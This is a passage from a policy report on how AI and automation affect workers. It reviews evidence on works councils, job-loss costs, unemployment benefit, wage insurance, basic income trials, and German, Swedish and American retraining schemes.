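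These estimates are more convincing than a simple comparison of firms, but doubts remain. Firms often make other changes when they buy robots, such as expanding, and the study has to assume that these changes are similar in plants with and without councils. The results held when Findeisen and colleagues allowed for plant size and for investment in property and computers, although allowing for investment made the retention effect larger and less precise. Their margins of error are also probably too narrow, because they treated each pair of workers as a separate case even though everyone in a plant shares the same robots, managers and council.

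Most of the evidence on AI itself comes from firms' own reports. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on a 2025 telephone survey of managers at 440 German companies, all with works councils. Among companies that used AI and saw productivity gains, 82% of managers said they used the gains to improve products and reduce errors, 70% to cut overtime, 68% to create more demanding jobs, and 47% to reduce the intensity of work. In 40% of these companies, the gains led to staff reductions.

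Krzywdzinski and Wotschack stress that the 40% of companies that cut staff are a minority. That share is still large given that every company surveyed has a works council, especially since managers may not like to admit to job cuts. The survey can't show whether companies without a council would have cut more. About two-thirds of managers and the same share of council members saw no effect on employment, and about a third of each group saw a slight decrease.

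The European data are also inconclusive about tasks. In Henseke's study, workers who used generative AI were 13 percentage points more likely than similar workers to report that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to report that it had created new ones. But AI was spreading fastest in jobs that were already changing, and after accounting for this, Henseke could no longer detect an effect of AI on tasks. As of 2024, employees with a say were using AI more, but it had not visibly changed what they did.

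### Whether productivity rises

The German plants with councils were already more productive before they bought robots. Their value added (roughly, sales minus spending on materials and services) per worker was about 12% higher than in similar plants without a council. After the robots arrived, the gap was about 30%. Findeisen and colleagues take this as support for their view that councils push firms towards better technology.

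The 12% lead is so uncertain that it could be zero or already 30%. The later gap is statistically significant, but the increase between the two is not. Each estimate also covers only around 170 to 200 observations, and the set of plants reporting figures changes between periods. It is safer to conclude that councils did not prevent plants from profiting from robots than that councils made the robots more profitable.

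A 1991 Finnish law provides a cleaner test, though not one about a particular technology. It gave employees in firms with at least 150 staff the right to representation on company boards. Because the law applied to firms based on their size and not on how well they treated their employees, better management is less likely to explain the results. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) used difference-in-differences and found that representation slightly raised productivity and firms' chances of survival. The firms also invested more per worker. Employees were no less likely to resign, and their pay, health and job satisfaction improved little, if at all. A 2008 law on representation at the workplace level had similarly small effects.

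Harju and colleagues concluded from interviews and surveys that representation helped workers and employers share information but did little to increase workers' power. They later found that firms with representation dismissed fewer people while Finland was in recession. This fits the German result that councils mattered most when employers had the strongest reasons to dismiss people.

Employers can also ask employees for ideas without giving them any formal rights. Nelson and Wilmers (2025), in *Earnings Effects of Direct Worker Voice in Production*, matched a survey of 30,000 American factories with records of worker pay and business results. Factories that used workers' input paid more and were more productive. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Wilmers argued that feedback is most useful while work is changing, such as when a shop starts handling deliveries and doesn't yet know which routines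 will work. The people doing the new work notice problems first. An AI pilot is similar.

The risk of crediting a practice with the effects of good management is also greatest here. A well-managed factory is more likely to ask its workers for ideas, pay them well and run efficiently, and a survey at one point in time can't fully separate the effect of asking workers from the effect of good management.

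Asking workers for ideas can also hurt them. Nelson and Wilmers tested whether employers use workers' input to take over what they know and weaken their position. They found higher pay instead, at least in manufacturing. The possibility is more worrying with AI. A factory employer usually needs the worker again for the next problem, but a preparer who explains how to read clients' handwritten papers may be improving the software that will replace her. Once the software can learn what she explains, her employer may need her less each time she helps.

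Firms may also use AI to collect workers' feedback. In *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, a research proposal presented in Berlin in October 2026, Tamme and Levin (2026) outline a randomised trial with about 2,000 consultants at a global consulting firm. One group would have no organised way to give feedback, another would answer surveys and talk with a human team coach, and the third would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. Tamme and Levin would then track each consultant's performance ratings for three to six months. The proposal has no results yet.

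The trial would separate two ways listening can raise performance. Employees know things that managers don't, so their suggestions can improve the work. People may also work better because they feel heard, even if nobody acts on what they say. Tamme and Levin think an AI agent might be better at collecting suggestions and worse at making people feel heard. The firm has room to collect more suggestions. In 2025 consultants there answered 60% of its weekly team surveys, and in a sample month only about one survey in five contained a written comment.

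Random assignment would deal with the problem that better firms consult workers more, which no other study in this field does as directly. The trial would still only test consultation, because none of the groups can veto a decision or send it to arbitration. The results will come from a single firm with highly educated staff, and success will be measured by supervisor and client ratings. An employer could use a positive result to justify replacing meetings with a chatbot, which might collect suggestions more efficiently but would not much help workers whose jobs are at risk.

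### Works councils that management leaves out

Comparisons of workplaces with and without a council treat all councils alike, but many councils have little part in decisions about technology. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also interviewed works council members at 233 of the companies they studied. Of these councils, 53% took part in introducing new technology, 44% in monitoring its use, and 35% in planning it, although German law says their involvement should begin at the planning stage. Employees themselves were involved slightly less often, in 49% of companies during introduction, 41% during monitoring and 32% during planning.

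About half of the councils work in what Krzywdzinski and Wotschack call a conflict-ridden world, where they have to fight for rights they already have by law. Councils and managers typically clash over how long a pilot may last, whether the council can bring in outside experts, and how managers may use performance data.

If half the councils in the robot study were equally marginal, and only the active ones changed anything, an average effect of 4 points would imply about 8 points where the council was active. This is speculative because the two studies cover different companies, years and technologies. A council may also influence a plan without taking part in it, since a manager who knows the council can block a monitoring tool may never propose one.

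Councils have been catching up on AI. The table compares the two rounds of the survey.

| Works councils and AI in German companies | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members who get enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Members who have enough opportunities for training on AI | 42% | 57% |
| Councils that had done nothing to build up knowledge of AI | 70% | 51% |
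| Members who report disputes with management over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| Councils that had used the legal right to an outside AI expert | 16% | 17% |
| Companies with an agreement specifically on AI | 4 | 31 |

The number of AI agreements rose from 2 to 12 in the 160 companies that took part in both survey rounds, so the growth is real even though the full sample changed between rounds. Most companies still have no such agreement, and existing ones may contain any of the loopholes already described, such as a narrow definition of AI.

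The share of councils using their right to an outside expert barely changed while AI use spread from 50% to 62% of the companies. Councils also reported that outside advice had become harder to get. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suspect that councils now need specialised advice on particular tools, which is scarcer than general advice. Some of the disputes over what counts as AI may be about money, because the answer determines whether the employer has to pay for the expert.

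Council members and managers both report that employees have become more willing to accept AI. The share of council members who thought acceptance was high rose from 28% to 40%, and the share of managers from 15% to 25%. In the first round of the survey, acceptance was higher where the council and employees were involved. Involvement may have raised acceptance, but managers may also be more willing to involve people when a tool is harmless and employees would have accepted it anyway. People's growing experience with chatbots in their private lives probably also explains part of the increase.

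These results come from companies that have a council and at least 50 employees, in industries where AI is likely to be useful. Conditions in the average German workplace are almost certainly worse. In an OECD survey of employers, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but they mainly consulted managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. TUAC also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm to satisfaction, stress and trust where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. TUAC has an interest in that conclusion, but it is what one would expect if influence matters more than consultation alone.

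### Why robots are a poor guide to chatbots

Employees bring much of the AI into German offices themselves, so a works council may get less warning of it than of a robot, which management plans for and buys at great expense. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees for *Low Barriers, High Stakes* and found that 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them often. Their study distinguishes between tools that an employer introduces and tools that employees start using by themselves. Most AI applications are in the second group, according to *Employees Use AI*, a summary by ZEW, the economic research institute in Mannheim.

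When employees bring in the tool themselves, the employer makes no purchase that the council can negotiate over. Suppose 60 of the 100 tax preparers paste clients' letters into a chatbot through their own accounts. Management can see the work getting faster and leave the next vacancies unfilled without announcing a system. The council's rights to information, consent and a social plan mostly depend on the employer taking some action, and here it seems to have taken none.

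Formal introduction of AI gives a works council something to act on. Arntz and colleagues found that when an employer introduces AI, employees use it more often, get more training and see larger productivity gains, but are also more likely to be supervised by AI. A council that presses management to bring informal use under official rules may therefore bring employees both more training and more AI supervision.

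The robot study covers production workers with years of experience, while AI seems to have hurt mainly young people applying for office jobs. The lower hiring in plants with councils suggests that a council may make it harder for these applicants to get hired. The Italian results are more reassuring because representation did not reduce hiring there, but that study didn't cover AI either.

Councils seem to have steered plants away from cheaper robots because a robot is a large purchase that a firm weighs carefully. A software subscription that costs little per employee can go through without much thought, and the firm can cancel it the next month. The costs of displacement could still make a firm think twice about dismissals, but hardly about buying the software.

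The closest test now under way is the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, which runs from November 2025 to September 2028. It combines official records on German firms with new surveys of employers to study whether works councils affect firms' decisions to adopt AI, the kind of AI they adopt and how they use it. The institute describes worker voice as a possible way to make firms use AI to support people instead of replacing them, but says it "remains largely unstudied".

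The researchers will face the familiar problem of separating the effect of councils from the many other differences between firms, because employees choose whether to elect one. By 2028, many firms will also be using AI tools that do far more than those on the market when the project began. But unlike a survey of satisfied managers, the firms' records could show whether councils reduce the number of jobs that AI eliminates or only shift the loss from current employees to future applicants, provided the researchers can see whom each firm hires as well as whom it keeps.

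## What losing a job costs, and insurance against it

The value of a works council to a tax preparer whose job it saves depends on what losing the job would have cost her. Suppose she earned $60,000 when the firm dismissed her, and five years later she earns $55,000 elsewhere, while her former colleagues have had raises and now earn $66,000. She is $11,000 a year behind them, more than twice the $5,000 drop in her own pay, and she also went months without earning anything. Economists therefore measure the cost of a layoff by matching people who lost their jobs with similar people who didn't, and following both for years.

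Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, measured earnings losses after job loss in the same way for seven European countries, using official records that link workers to employers. They studied people aged 50 or under who had been in their job for at least three years, at workplaces with at least 50 employees. They counted workers as displaced if they left in a year when the workplace lost at least 30% of its staff, since people who leave during a mass layoff have rarely chosen to go. They matched each displaced worker with someone of the same sex, in the same industry and year, with similar age, pay, time in the job and size of employer. They counted years without work as zero earnings.

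| Loss compared with matched workers | Yearly earnings after 1 year | Yearly earnings after 5 years | Share in work after 5 years | Daily pay of those in work after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% |
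| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −17% |

Figures from separate studies are hard to compare. Published estimates for France alone range from 16% to 36%, and Bertheau and colleagues found that their own estimates could double if they required the matched workers to stay with one employer throughout.

The gap between north and south comes mainly from people who don't get back to work. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, between 15% and 25% of workers displaced in 2010 had not found a new job five years later, and women were more likely than men to leave the workforce permanently. Those who do find work earn less per day in every country, partly because they move to employers that pay everyone less. Moving to these employers explains about a third of the wage loss in Spain and all of it in Portugal.

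Denmark and Sweden also have the most generous welfare states of the seven. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss* (2022), from the Finnish research institute VATT, concludes that labour market policies could narrow the differences. That seems likely, but seven countries are too few to show which policies matter. The study also leaves out workers over 50, who tend to lose the most. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites American research in which older workers lost more than twice as much as younger ones, and other studies in which incomes stayed unstable for 15 to 20 years.

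### When the old occupation has changed

Workers lose more earnings after a layoff if their occupation has changed since they learned it. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used online job advertisements to measure the growth in each occupation's computer and software requirements between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with changes in the earnings of displaced Americans. Earnings fell most for people displaced from the occupations where these requirements had grown fastest.

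The loss came from people who left their occupation. New vacancies there required skills they didn't have, so they moved to jobs where they could still use what they knew but earned less. A tax preparer who has entered figures by hand for 15 years might likewise find that every firm now wants someone who can set up and check AI tools.

Software made jobs more demanding in the decade Braxton and Taska studied, but AI may not always do so. A tool can also make a job easier, as satellite navigation did for taxi drivers. A displaced worker could then return to their old occupation, but would have to compete with many more people for it, at lower pay.

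### Who could recover

To find out which Americans in exposed jobs could cope with a layoff, Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations on adaptive capacity, meaning how well their workers could get through a job loss and find new work. The score gives equal weight to four things: savings that workers can spend quickly; how closely their skills match those used in other occupations, especially growing ones; the density of jobs where they live; and the share aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. An occupation with a score of 30 ranks above the occupations of 30% of American workers.

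| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (0 to 100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Tax preparers | 62% | 30 | 74,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

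*Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 37.1 million people work in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt to losing a job. Another 6.1 million, 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for this capacity. Most of these 6.1 million do clerical or administrative work, and 86% are women.

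These vulnerable jobs are most common, as a share of employment, in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. But the share ranges only from 2.4% to 6.9% across 927 areas. In its analysis, Brookings, a research institute in Washington, considers this even spread of clerical work encouraging, because people who lose such jobs may find others nearby. American factory towns that lost out to Chinese imports lacked this advantage.

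The scores describe occupations, so they miss financial differences between individual workers, such as a secretary who has paid off her house or an analyst with no savings. They also rest on the assumption that related occupations keep hiring. An analyst's skills may transfer easily to accounting and marketing, but that helps little if AI cuts hiring in all three. Manning and Aguirre accept that past patterns may not hold if AI reshapes the whole economy. The main version of the score also counts older workers as the only disadvantaged age group, although AI seems to have hurt mainly young people so far, and a poor start to a career can lower pay for years.

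### Unemployment benefit

A layoff brings two losses that insurance could cover: the months without pay and the lower pay afterwards. Unemployment benefits replace part of the pay lost during the months without work. In the United States, each state runs a scheme under federal rules and funds it mainly through payroll taxes. To qualify, people must have lost their job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over roughly the previous year, and be looking for work.

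Most US states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a July 2026 brief from the think tank Equitable Growth. Benefits in Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. In 2022, almost 75% of the unemployed people who might have qualified had not applied, some because the rules confused them or the application was too complicated.

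Equitable Growth cites Californian data from 2000 to 2020 showing that benefits at current levels do little to slow people's return to work, which is the usual objection to them. It also argues that benefits give people time to find a better job, but the evidence for this is weaker. In studies that Manning and Aguirre review, nine more weeks of benefit raised pay in the next job by only 0.5% in Austria, and longer benefits lowered it in Germany. One likely reason is that employers offer less to people who have been out of work for longer.

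### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance starts to pay once the worker has taken a new job. Private insurers barely offer it, probably because the people most likely to buy it would be those who expect to lose their jobs. Severance pay partly serves the same purpose, and IZA World of Labor's *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* calls it "scheduled" wage insurance because the amount follows a fixed schedule rather than the actual loss. A worker with ten years' service gets the same severance whether she finds a better job next week or never works again.

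The United States insured actual pay losses from 2009 to 2022, after a pilot that began in 2002, through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the gap between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 in total over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. The two years began when the worker found a job or when their unemployment benefit ran out, whichever came first.

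Suppose the preparer is 52, earned $60,000 and takes a job at $45,000. The gap is $15,000, so she gets $7,500 a year, or $625 a month. After 16 months she reaches the $10,000 limit and the payments stop.

| | New pay | Wage insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $45,000 | $7,500 | $52,500 |
| Second year | $45,000 | $2,500 | $47,500 |
| Third year | $45,000 | $0 | $45,000 |

She loses $30,000 in pay over the first two years and gets a third of it back. If she had found the job a year after her unemployment benefit ended, she would have had one year of cover left and received $7,500.

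The payment encourages her to return to work sooner. It makes a $45,000 job worth $52,500 to her in the first year, so she is more likely to accept it. She also has more reason to look for work, because any offer is worth more to her.

At her old salary, though, any new job paying $50,000 or less would bring her the same $10,000 in total, so a bigger pay cut wouldn't bring more help. A job paying $51,000 would bring her nothing from the scheme, leaving her $8,000 worse off over two years than a job paying $50,000. Most recipients were not in this position, since 85% never reached the $10,000 limit and the average payment was about $5,600.

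### What the American scheme achieved

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit for wage insurance as a natural experiment. Someone who loses a job at 49 is much like someone who loses one at 51, but only the older worker could claim the insurance straight away. American disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove this effect, the paper makes the same comparison among workers whose applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) were refused by the Department of Labor. These workers faced the same change in disability rules but had no wage insurance. The two groups together included 76,500 people who lost their jobs after about 2008.

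Two years after the layoff, employment in the approved group was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit of 50 than just below it. In the refused group it was 7.7 points lower. The difference between these figures, roughly 16 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance. Nearly half of that estimate depends on the assumption that disability benefits had a similar effect in both groups. Evidence from age 55 supports the assumption. Disability rules loosen again at that age but wage insurance doesn't change, and employment dropped in the approved group much as it had in the refused group at 50.

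Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect disappeared by the fourth. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more than they otherwise would have, not counting the insurance payments. This is a gain of about 27% over the $68,630 that comparable ineligible workers earned.

Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. Eligible workers were out of work for nearly 15 months on average, compared with nearly 18 for similar workers without the insurance. Pay in the new job was no lower, perhaps because employers offer more to people who have been out of work for less time. But about 80% of workers found a job within four years with or without the insurance. The insurance also did not move people into growing industries, as its supporters had hoped it would. These findings apply only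 to people who lost their jobs at around 50.

Hyman and colleagues estimate that wage insurance under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration. The government recovered $10,818 per worker, slightly over half from savings on unemployment benefits and the rest from taxes on higher earnings. An ordinary scheme would save less on benefits, because people on TAA could draw them for much longer than the usual 26 weeks if they retrained. On these figures, the extra tax alone would still cover the cost. TAA as a whole spent about $27,000 per participant between 2009 and 2022, mostly on training and extended benefits.

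Other evidence on wage insurance is less favourable. In a 2021 study, Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers displaced in their early fifties with those displaced in their late forties, and found that the employment gap closed and later earnings were equal or slightly lower. They now think this comparison was biased against wage insurance, because older workers do worse after a layoff anyway. A Canadian experiment that covered 75% of the pay gap had modest effects, but people had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. A German scheme required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few did. These rules probably explain part of the difference in results, and a simple design seems to matter a lot.

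The larger uncertainty is how wage insurance would work if many more people could get it. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans making new claims for unemployment benefit were eligible, so the scheme barely affected anyone else. If it covered most displaced workers, some would get jobs that others would have taken. Employers did not know which applicants qualified, but they could start to assume that most did and offer lower pay. Both effects would be strongest if AI displaced many people with similar skills at once, which is also when governments would most want such a scheme.

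### Proving that AI caused the layoff

Workers could get wage insurance only if the Department of Labor accepted that trade had cost them their jobs. Workers or their representatives filed a petition, and an investigator decided whether the employer had lost sales to imports, had moved production abroad, or was a supplier or customer of a firm that had. Investigators could demand confidential company records but still needed considerable judgement to tell job losses caused by trade from those caused by automation. The department approved about 61% of petitions over the life of the programme. Many refused petitions were much like approved ones, and the outcome depended partly on which investigator got the case.

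*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) concludes that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. The Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, draws the lesson that help for people displaced by AI has to match the scale of the disruption, come quickly and leave workers a choice.

Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder still. Suppose the tax firm dismisses 14 preparers in a year when it has bought an AI assistant, lost a large client and realised that it hired too many people after the pandemic. Even its managers may not know how many preparers they would have dismissed without the assistant. A competitor that has never used AI might also dismiss people because the assistant lets the tax firm charge less. And where employees use chatbots on their own accounts, an investigator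 may find no record of the employer buying AI.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are poor evidence of whether AI caused them because, as Brookings points out, blaming AI can sound better than admitting to overhiring. Employers would have another reason to blame AI if doing so got departing staff extra money, but they would avoid blaming it if the firm had to pay.

There is a reasonable case for tying help to the cause of a job loss. The Century Foundation, another American think tank, proposed in an older report that the government extend TAA to jobs lost to technology. It saw TAA as a ready-made package of income support, retraining, health cover and wage insurance, and as a way for the winners from technological change to help those who lose. Limiting help by cause also keeps costs down, at least on paper. But two preparers with the same loss would get different help because of a cause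 that neither can prove. It would be simpler to base payments on things a government can check, such as how long someone held the job, whether the employer ended it, and how far their pay fell.

### People without a job to lose

None of these schemes covers young people who were never hired. Unemployment benefit requires a record of earnings, severance depends on years of service, and wage insurance requires a previous wage to compare with the new one. American wage insurance was also limited to workers aged 50 or older. If AI has hurt young workers mainly by reducing hiring, most of the people it has affected so far would get nothing, however generous the payments.

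Monroe (2026), in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, wants social insurance to support new and returning jobseekers as well as people who have lost a job. Unemployment insurance usually excludes gig workers and the self-employed too, because no employer pays the tax that funds the benefit. Governments choose whom to exclude. Denmark, for example, lets new graduates draw a reduced unemployment benefit if they join an insurance fund soon after they finish their studies. A benefit like this supports people while they look for work, but it does not create a first job for them.

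### The proposals of 2026

In its July brief, Equitable Growth called for higher, longer-lasting and more accessible unemployment benefits, but warned that even a reformed system would fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Its longer November plan, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, argues mainly that uncertainty about how fast and how far AI will displace workers is no excuse for failing to help them now.

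Most other proposals differ on whether AI has to be the cause:

- Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would strengthen support for people who lose a job "for any reason".
- Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan*, from a centre-left think tank, would bring back wage insurance for people over a certain age who have to take lower-paid work "due to AI disruption", and wants technology owners to pay for its plan.
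- Marinescu, in *Resilient by Design*, a 2025 paper that is part of the same debate, proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. She would add a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector, which could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy.

In the autumn, Robert Litan, who has proposed wage insurance since the 1980s, published a plan with cost estimates, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with a union. Unions in Denmark and Sweden have close ties to the funds that pay unemployment benefit, which probably helps explain their high membership. American employers would probably resist the plan because it could raise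 union membership.

The first objection to these measures is cost. Raising unemployment benefit to half of previous pay, the lower of two levels that experts have proposed, would give the $60,000 preparer $15,000 over 26 weeks, compared with about $10,000 at the average benefit in Hyman and colleagues' calculations. At 75% of pay, she would get $22,500. Wage insurance is cheaper per person, but its cost depends on its limits. Without the $10,000 cap, the same preparer would receive $15,000, and opening the scheme to younger workers would include many who would have found a job quickly anyway. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted, adaptable measures on the grounds that AI's effects will be uneven.

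The second objection is that unemployment benefit encourages people to wait too long for a job, and that wage insurance encourages them to take a bad one too soon. The American evidence gives little support to either concern at the payment levels tried so far. Nobody has tested benefits at 75% of pay alongside wage insurance for all ages, so the evidence is less informative about the most ambitious plans.

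### What basic income trials have found

A basic income is a regular cash payment that people keep whether or not they work. Recipients don't have to prove why they are out of work or show an earnings record, so it would reach both the displaced preparer and the graduate who can't find a first job.

Finland tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018 by paying €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people, who kept the money if they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than a comparison group, and they reported greater wellbeing. But the government had tightened the rules on ordinary unemployment benefit at the start of that year, so the small gain in work is hard to interpret.

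Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 on a trial that gave 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group got $50 a month. Recipients of the $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The recipients did not end up in better jobs, and they spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their working less costs the public budget money, but it does not necessarily make them worse off.

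The two trials suggest that a modest basic income doesn't make people stop working but doesn't do much to get them into work. Neither trial recruited people because technology had displaced them. The payments went to too few people to require a tax rise, and because they were temporary, participants had good reason to keep their jobs.

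## Training workers and moving them into other jobs

Workers who receive only a cash payment have to find other work on their own. Training and placement programmes help them do this. Some keep workers with their current employer while they learn a different job there. Others help them move to a new employer, sometimes after a course.

### Staying with the same employer

German firms that run short of work can cut hours instead of jobs. Under short-time work (*Kurzarbeit*), the Federal Employment Agency replaces 60% of the net pay that employees lose, or 67% if they have children. Millions were on the scheme in spring 2020, but it is small in normal years. In 2025 it cost €1.3 billion, or 2.4% of the agency's budget, while unemployment benefit took up about half, according to Sozialpolitik aktuell's *Struktur der Ausgaben aus dem Haushalt der Bundesagentur für Arbeit 2025*.

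Short-time work suits firms whose orders will come back, and the law requires the shortage of work to be temporary. When software takes over tax preparers' typing, that work is probably gone for good, so short-time pay would only postpone the dismissals. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that a comparable Italian scheme after 2008 saved jobs while the subsidy lasted, but mostly not afterwards.

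In April 2024 Germany added a training allowance (*Qualifizierungsgeld*) for firms whose work is changing permanently. Employees keep their contracts while they attend a course of more than 120 hours, and the federal employment agency pays 60% or 67% of the net pay they lose. The employer pays for the course and can top up the allowance.

Suppose the German tax firm wants to turn the 14 preparers it no longer needs for typing into advisers. A firm with fewer than 250 employees qualifies if structural change means that at least 10% of its staff need training, so 14 out of 100 is enough. For larger firms, the threshold is 20%. A preparer who takes home €2,500 a month would get €1,500 while she studies full-time, or €1,675 if she has a child, for up to three and a half years. The firm would not pay her wage during that time.

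The allowance also requires a works agreement or a company-specific collective agreement that covers the trainees' prospects of lasting employment at the firm. This gives the works council a say in which jobs the training leads to, if the firm wants the money. Only firms with fewer than ten employees can use the allowance without such an agreement, and most German workplaces have no works council. Few firms seem to have used it so far. Employers can train people as advisers only if they have advisory work to offer, and those that do may find it quicker to hire an adviser.

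If the jobs will be cut anyway, the firm and the council can agree to use a transfer company. The preparers end their contracts with the tax firm and work for the transfer company for up to 12 months while it helps them look for jobs and courses. The agency again pays 60% or 67% of their net pay, and the old employer often adds to it.

### Sweden starts before the last working day

Swedish unions and employers' organisations have run job security councils under collective agreements since the 1970s. Employers covered by an agreement pay a small percentage of their payroll to a council. When they dismiss someone for lack of work, an adviser from the council helps that person plan, apply for jobs and find courses.

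People without a collective agreement used to be left out. An October 2022 reform gave them a right to up to 12 months of basic support from a public body run by the government agency Kammarkollegiet. The state also compensates employers that pay into a registered council. If their agreements provide for it, councils can offer more than the basic package, such as longer help, extra money or advice before anyone has received notice.

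Kammarkollegiet published its first results in February 2026, in *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet*. About 37,000 people a year start this support. People dismissed for lack of work typically start 60 to 80 days before their last working day. Those on fixed-term contracts typically start only when the job ends, probably because they learn late whether their employer will renew the contract.

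Of the people dismissed for lack of work who started in 2023, 51% were never unemployed. Another 38% became unemployed but later found work or began to study, half of them within about three months. The remaining 11% became unemployed and had neither found work nor begun to study by June 2025.

Those figures are good, but the agency had no comparison group. The 51% also includes people who retired or went on sick leave. People are most likely to leave the support in the first week, when about 6% do, compared with 2% to 2.5% in a typical later week. Kammarkollegiet suggests that some early leavers would have managed without help.

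Another part of the reform pays people to study. Recipients must have worked at least 16 hours a week, on average, for eight of the past 14 years and for 12 of the past 24 months. The grant replaces 80% of pay up to a ceiling, for at most 44 weeks of full-time study, and recipients can also borrow. According to *Studiestödet 2025*, a report by the student finance agency CSN, the maximum grant was 5,580 kronor a week in 2025. The average recipient had earned 448,900 kronor a year, so the maximum grant replaced about 65% of that person's pay before tax.

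The scheme started slowly. By the end of 2024, 68,900 people had applied and the agency had approved only 23% of the cases it had decided, according to an earlier report by CSN. After the rules changed, the number of recipients rose by 68% to 20,900 in 2025, but the agency still paid out only about 2 billion of the 4.4 billion kronor set aside for grants. Seven in ten recipients were 40 or older. The work requirement in practice excludes everyone under 27, so the scheme can't help the young people whom AI seems to have hurt most.

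### What trials of industry-focused training found

Swedish figures can't separate the effect of the help from the state of the job market. American researchers have separated the two by using lotteries to decide who gets a place. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four such trials, covering eight programmes and 6,465 people. Each programme trained people for jobs in one or a few industries, such as IT or health care. Staff screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, and the lottery chose among those who passed.

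Most participants were Black or Hispanic, had low incomes and lacked a degree. Except at Project Quest, most were also out of work when they applied. The table compares their earnings with those of people who lost the lottery and counts years from the draw.

| Trial | Who took part | Length of training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | Low-income adults in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 12% in years 6 to 7 |
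| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | Low-income adults in New York, Boston and Milwaukee | Mostly 2 to 20 weeks | 29% | None after year 2 |
| Year Up | People aged 18 to 24 with a high school diploma | Six months of classes and a six-month internship | 39% | 34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest | Mostly Hispanic women in San Antonio, training for health care | 1 to 3 years | Slightly negative | 15% in year 11 |

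Gains from earlier American training programmes usually faded, but the gains from these programmes lasted and came mainly from better-paid jobs. These programmes also raised employment at first, but that effect disappeared within a few years.

Course length doesn't explain which programmes did well. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership (WRTP) in Milwaukee ran courses of two to eight weeks and raised earnings in the second year by at least 27%. Project Quest's courses lasted one to three years, but it didn't raise earnings by as much in any year. Among the WorkAdvance providers, Per Scholas taught IT for 15 weeks and raised earnings by 31% over the second and third years, while St. Nick's Alliance taught pest control and environmental clean-up for 5 to 12 weeks and had essentially no effect on earnings.

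The job a program trains people for explains more of the difference in results. St. Nick's got more people into its chosen industry, but that industry paid about the same as the jobs they would have found anyway. At Per Scholas, the share of people working in IT rose by 42 percentage points, and one of the most common jobs was network administrator, which pays more than $60,000 a year on average. At another provider, Towards Employment, the most common target job was personal care aide, which paid an average of $13,000.

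Employers' commitment also seems to matter. WRTP is an association of employers and unions that designs courses when firms ask for them, and worker representatives play a central part in running it. Year Up's internships are often at large corporations. In both cases an employer has put in time or money before the course ends, so there is probably a vacancy when it does. Firms that act alone tend to offer too little of this training because competitors can hire the people they train.

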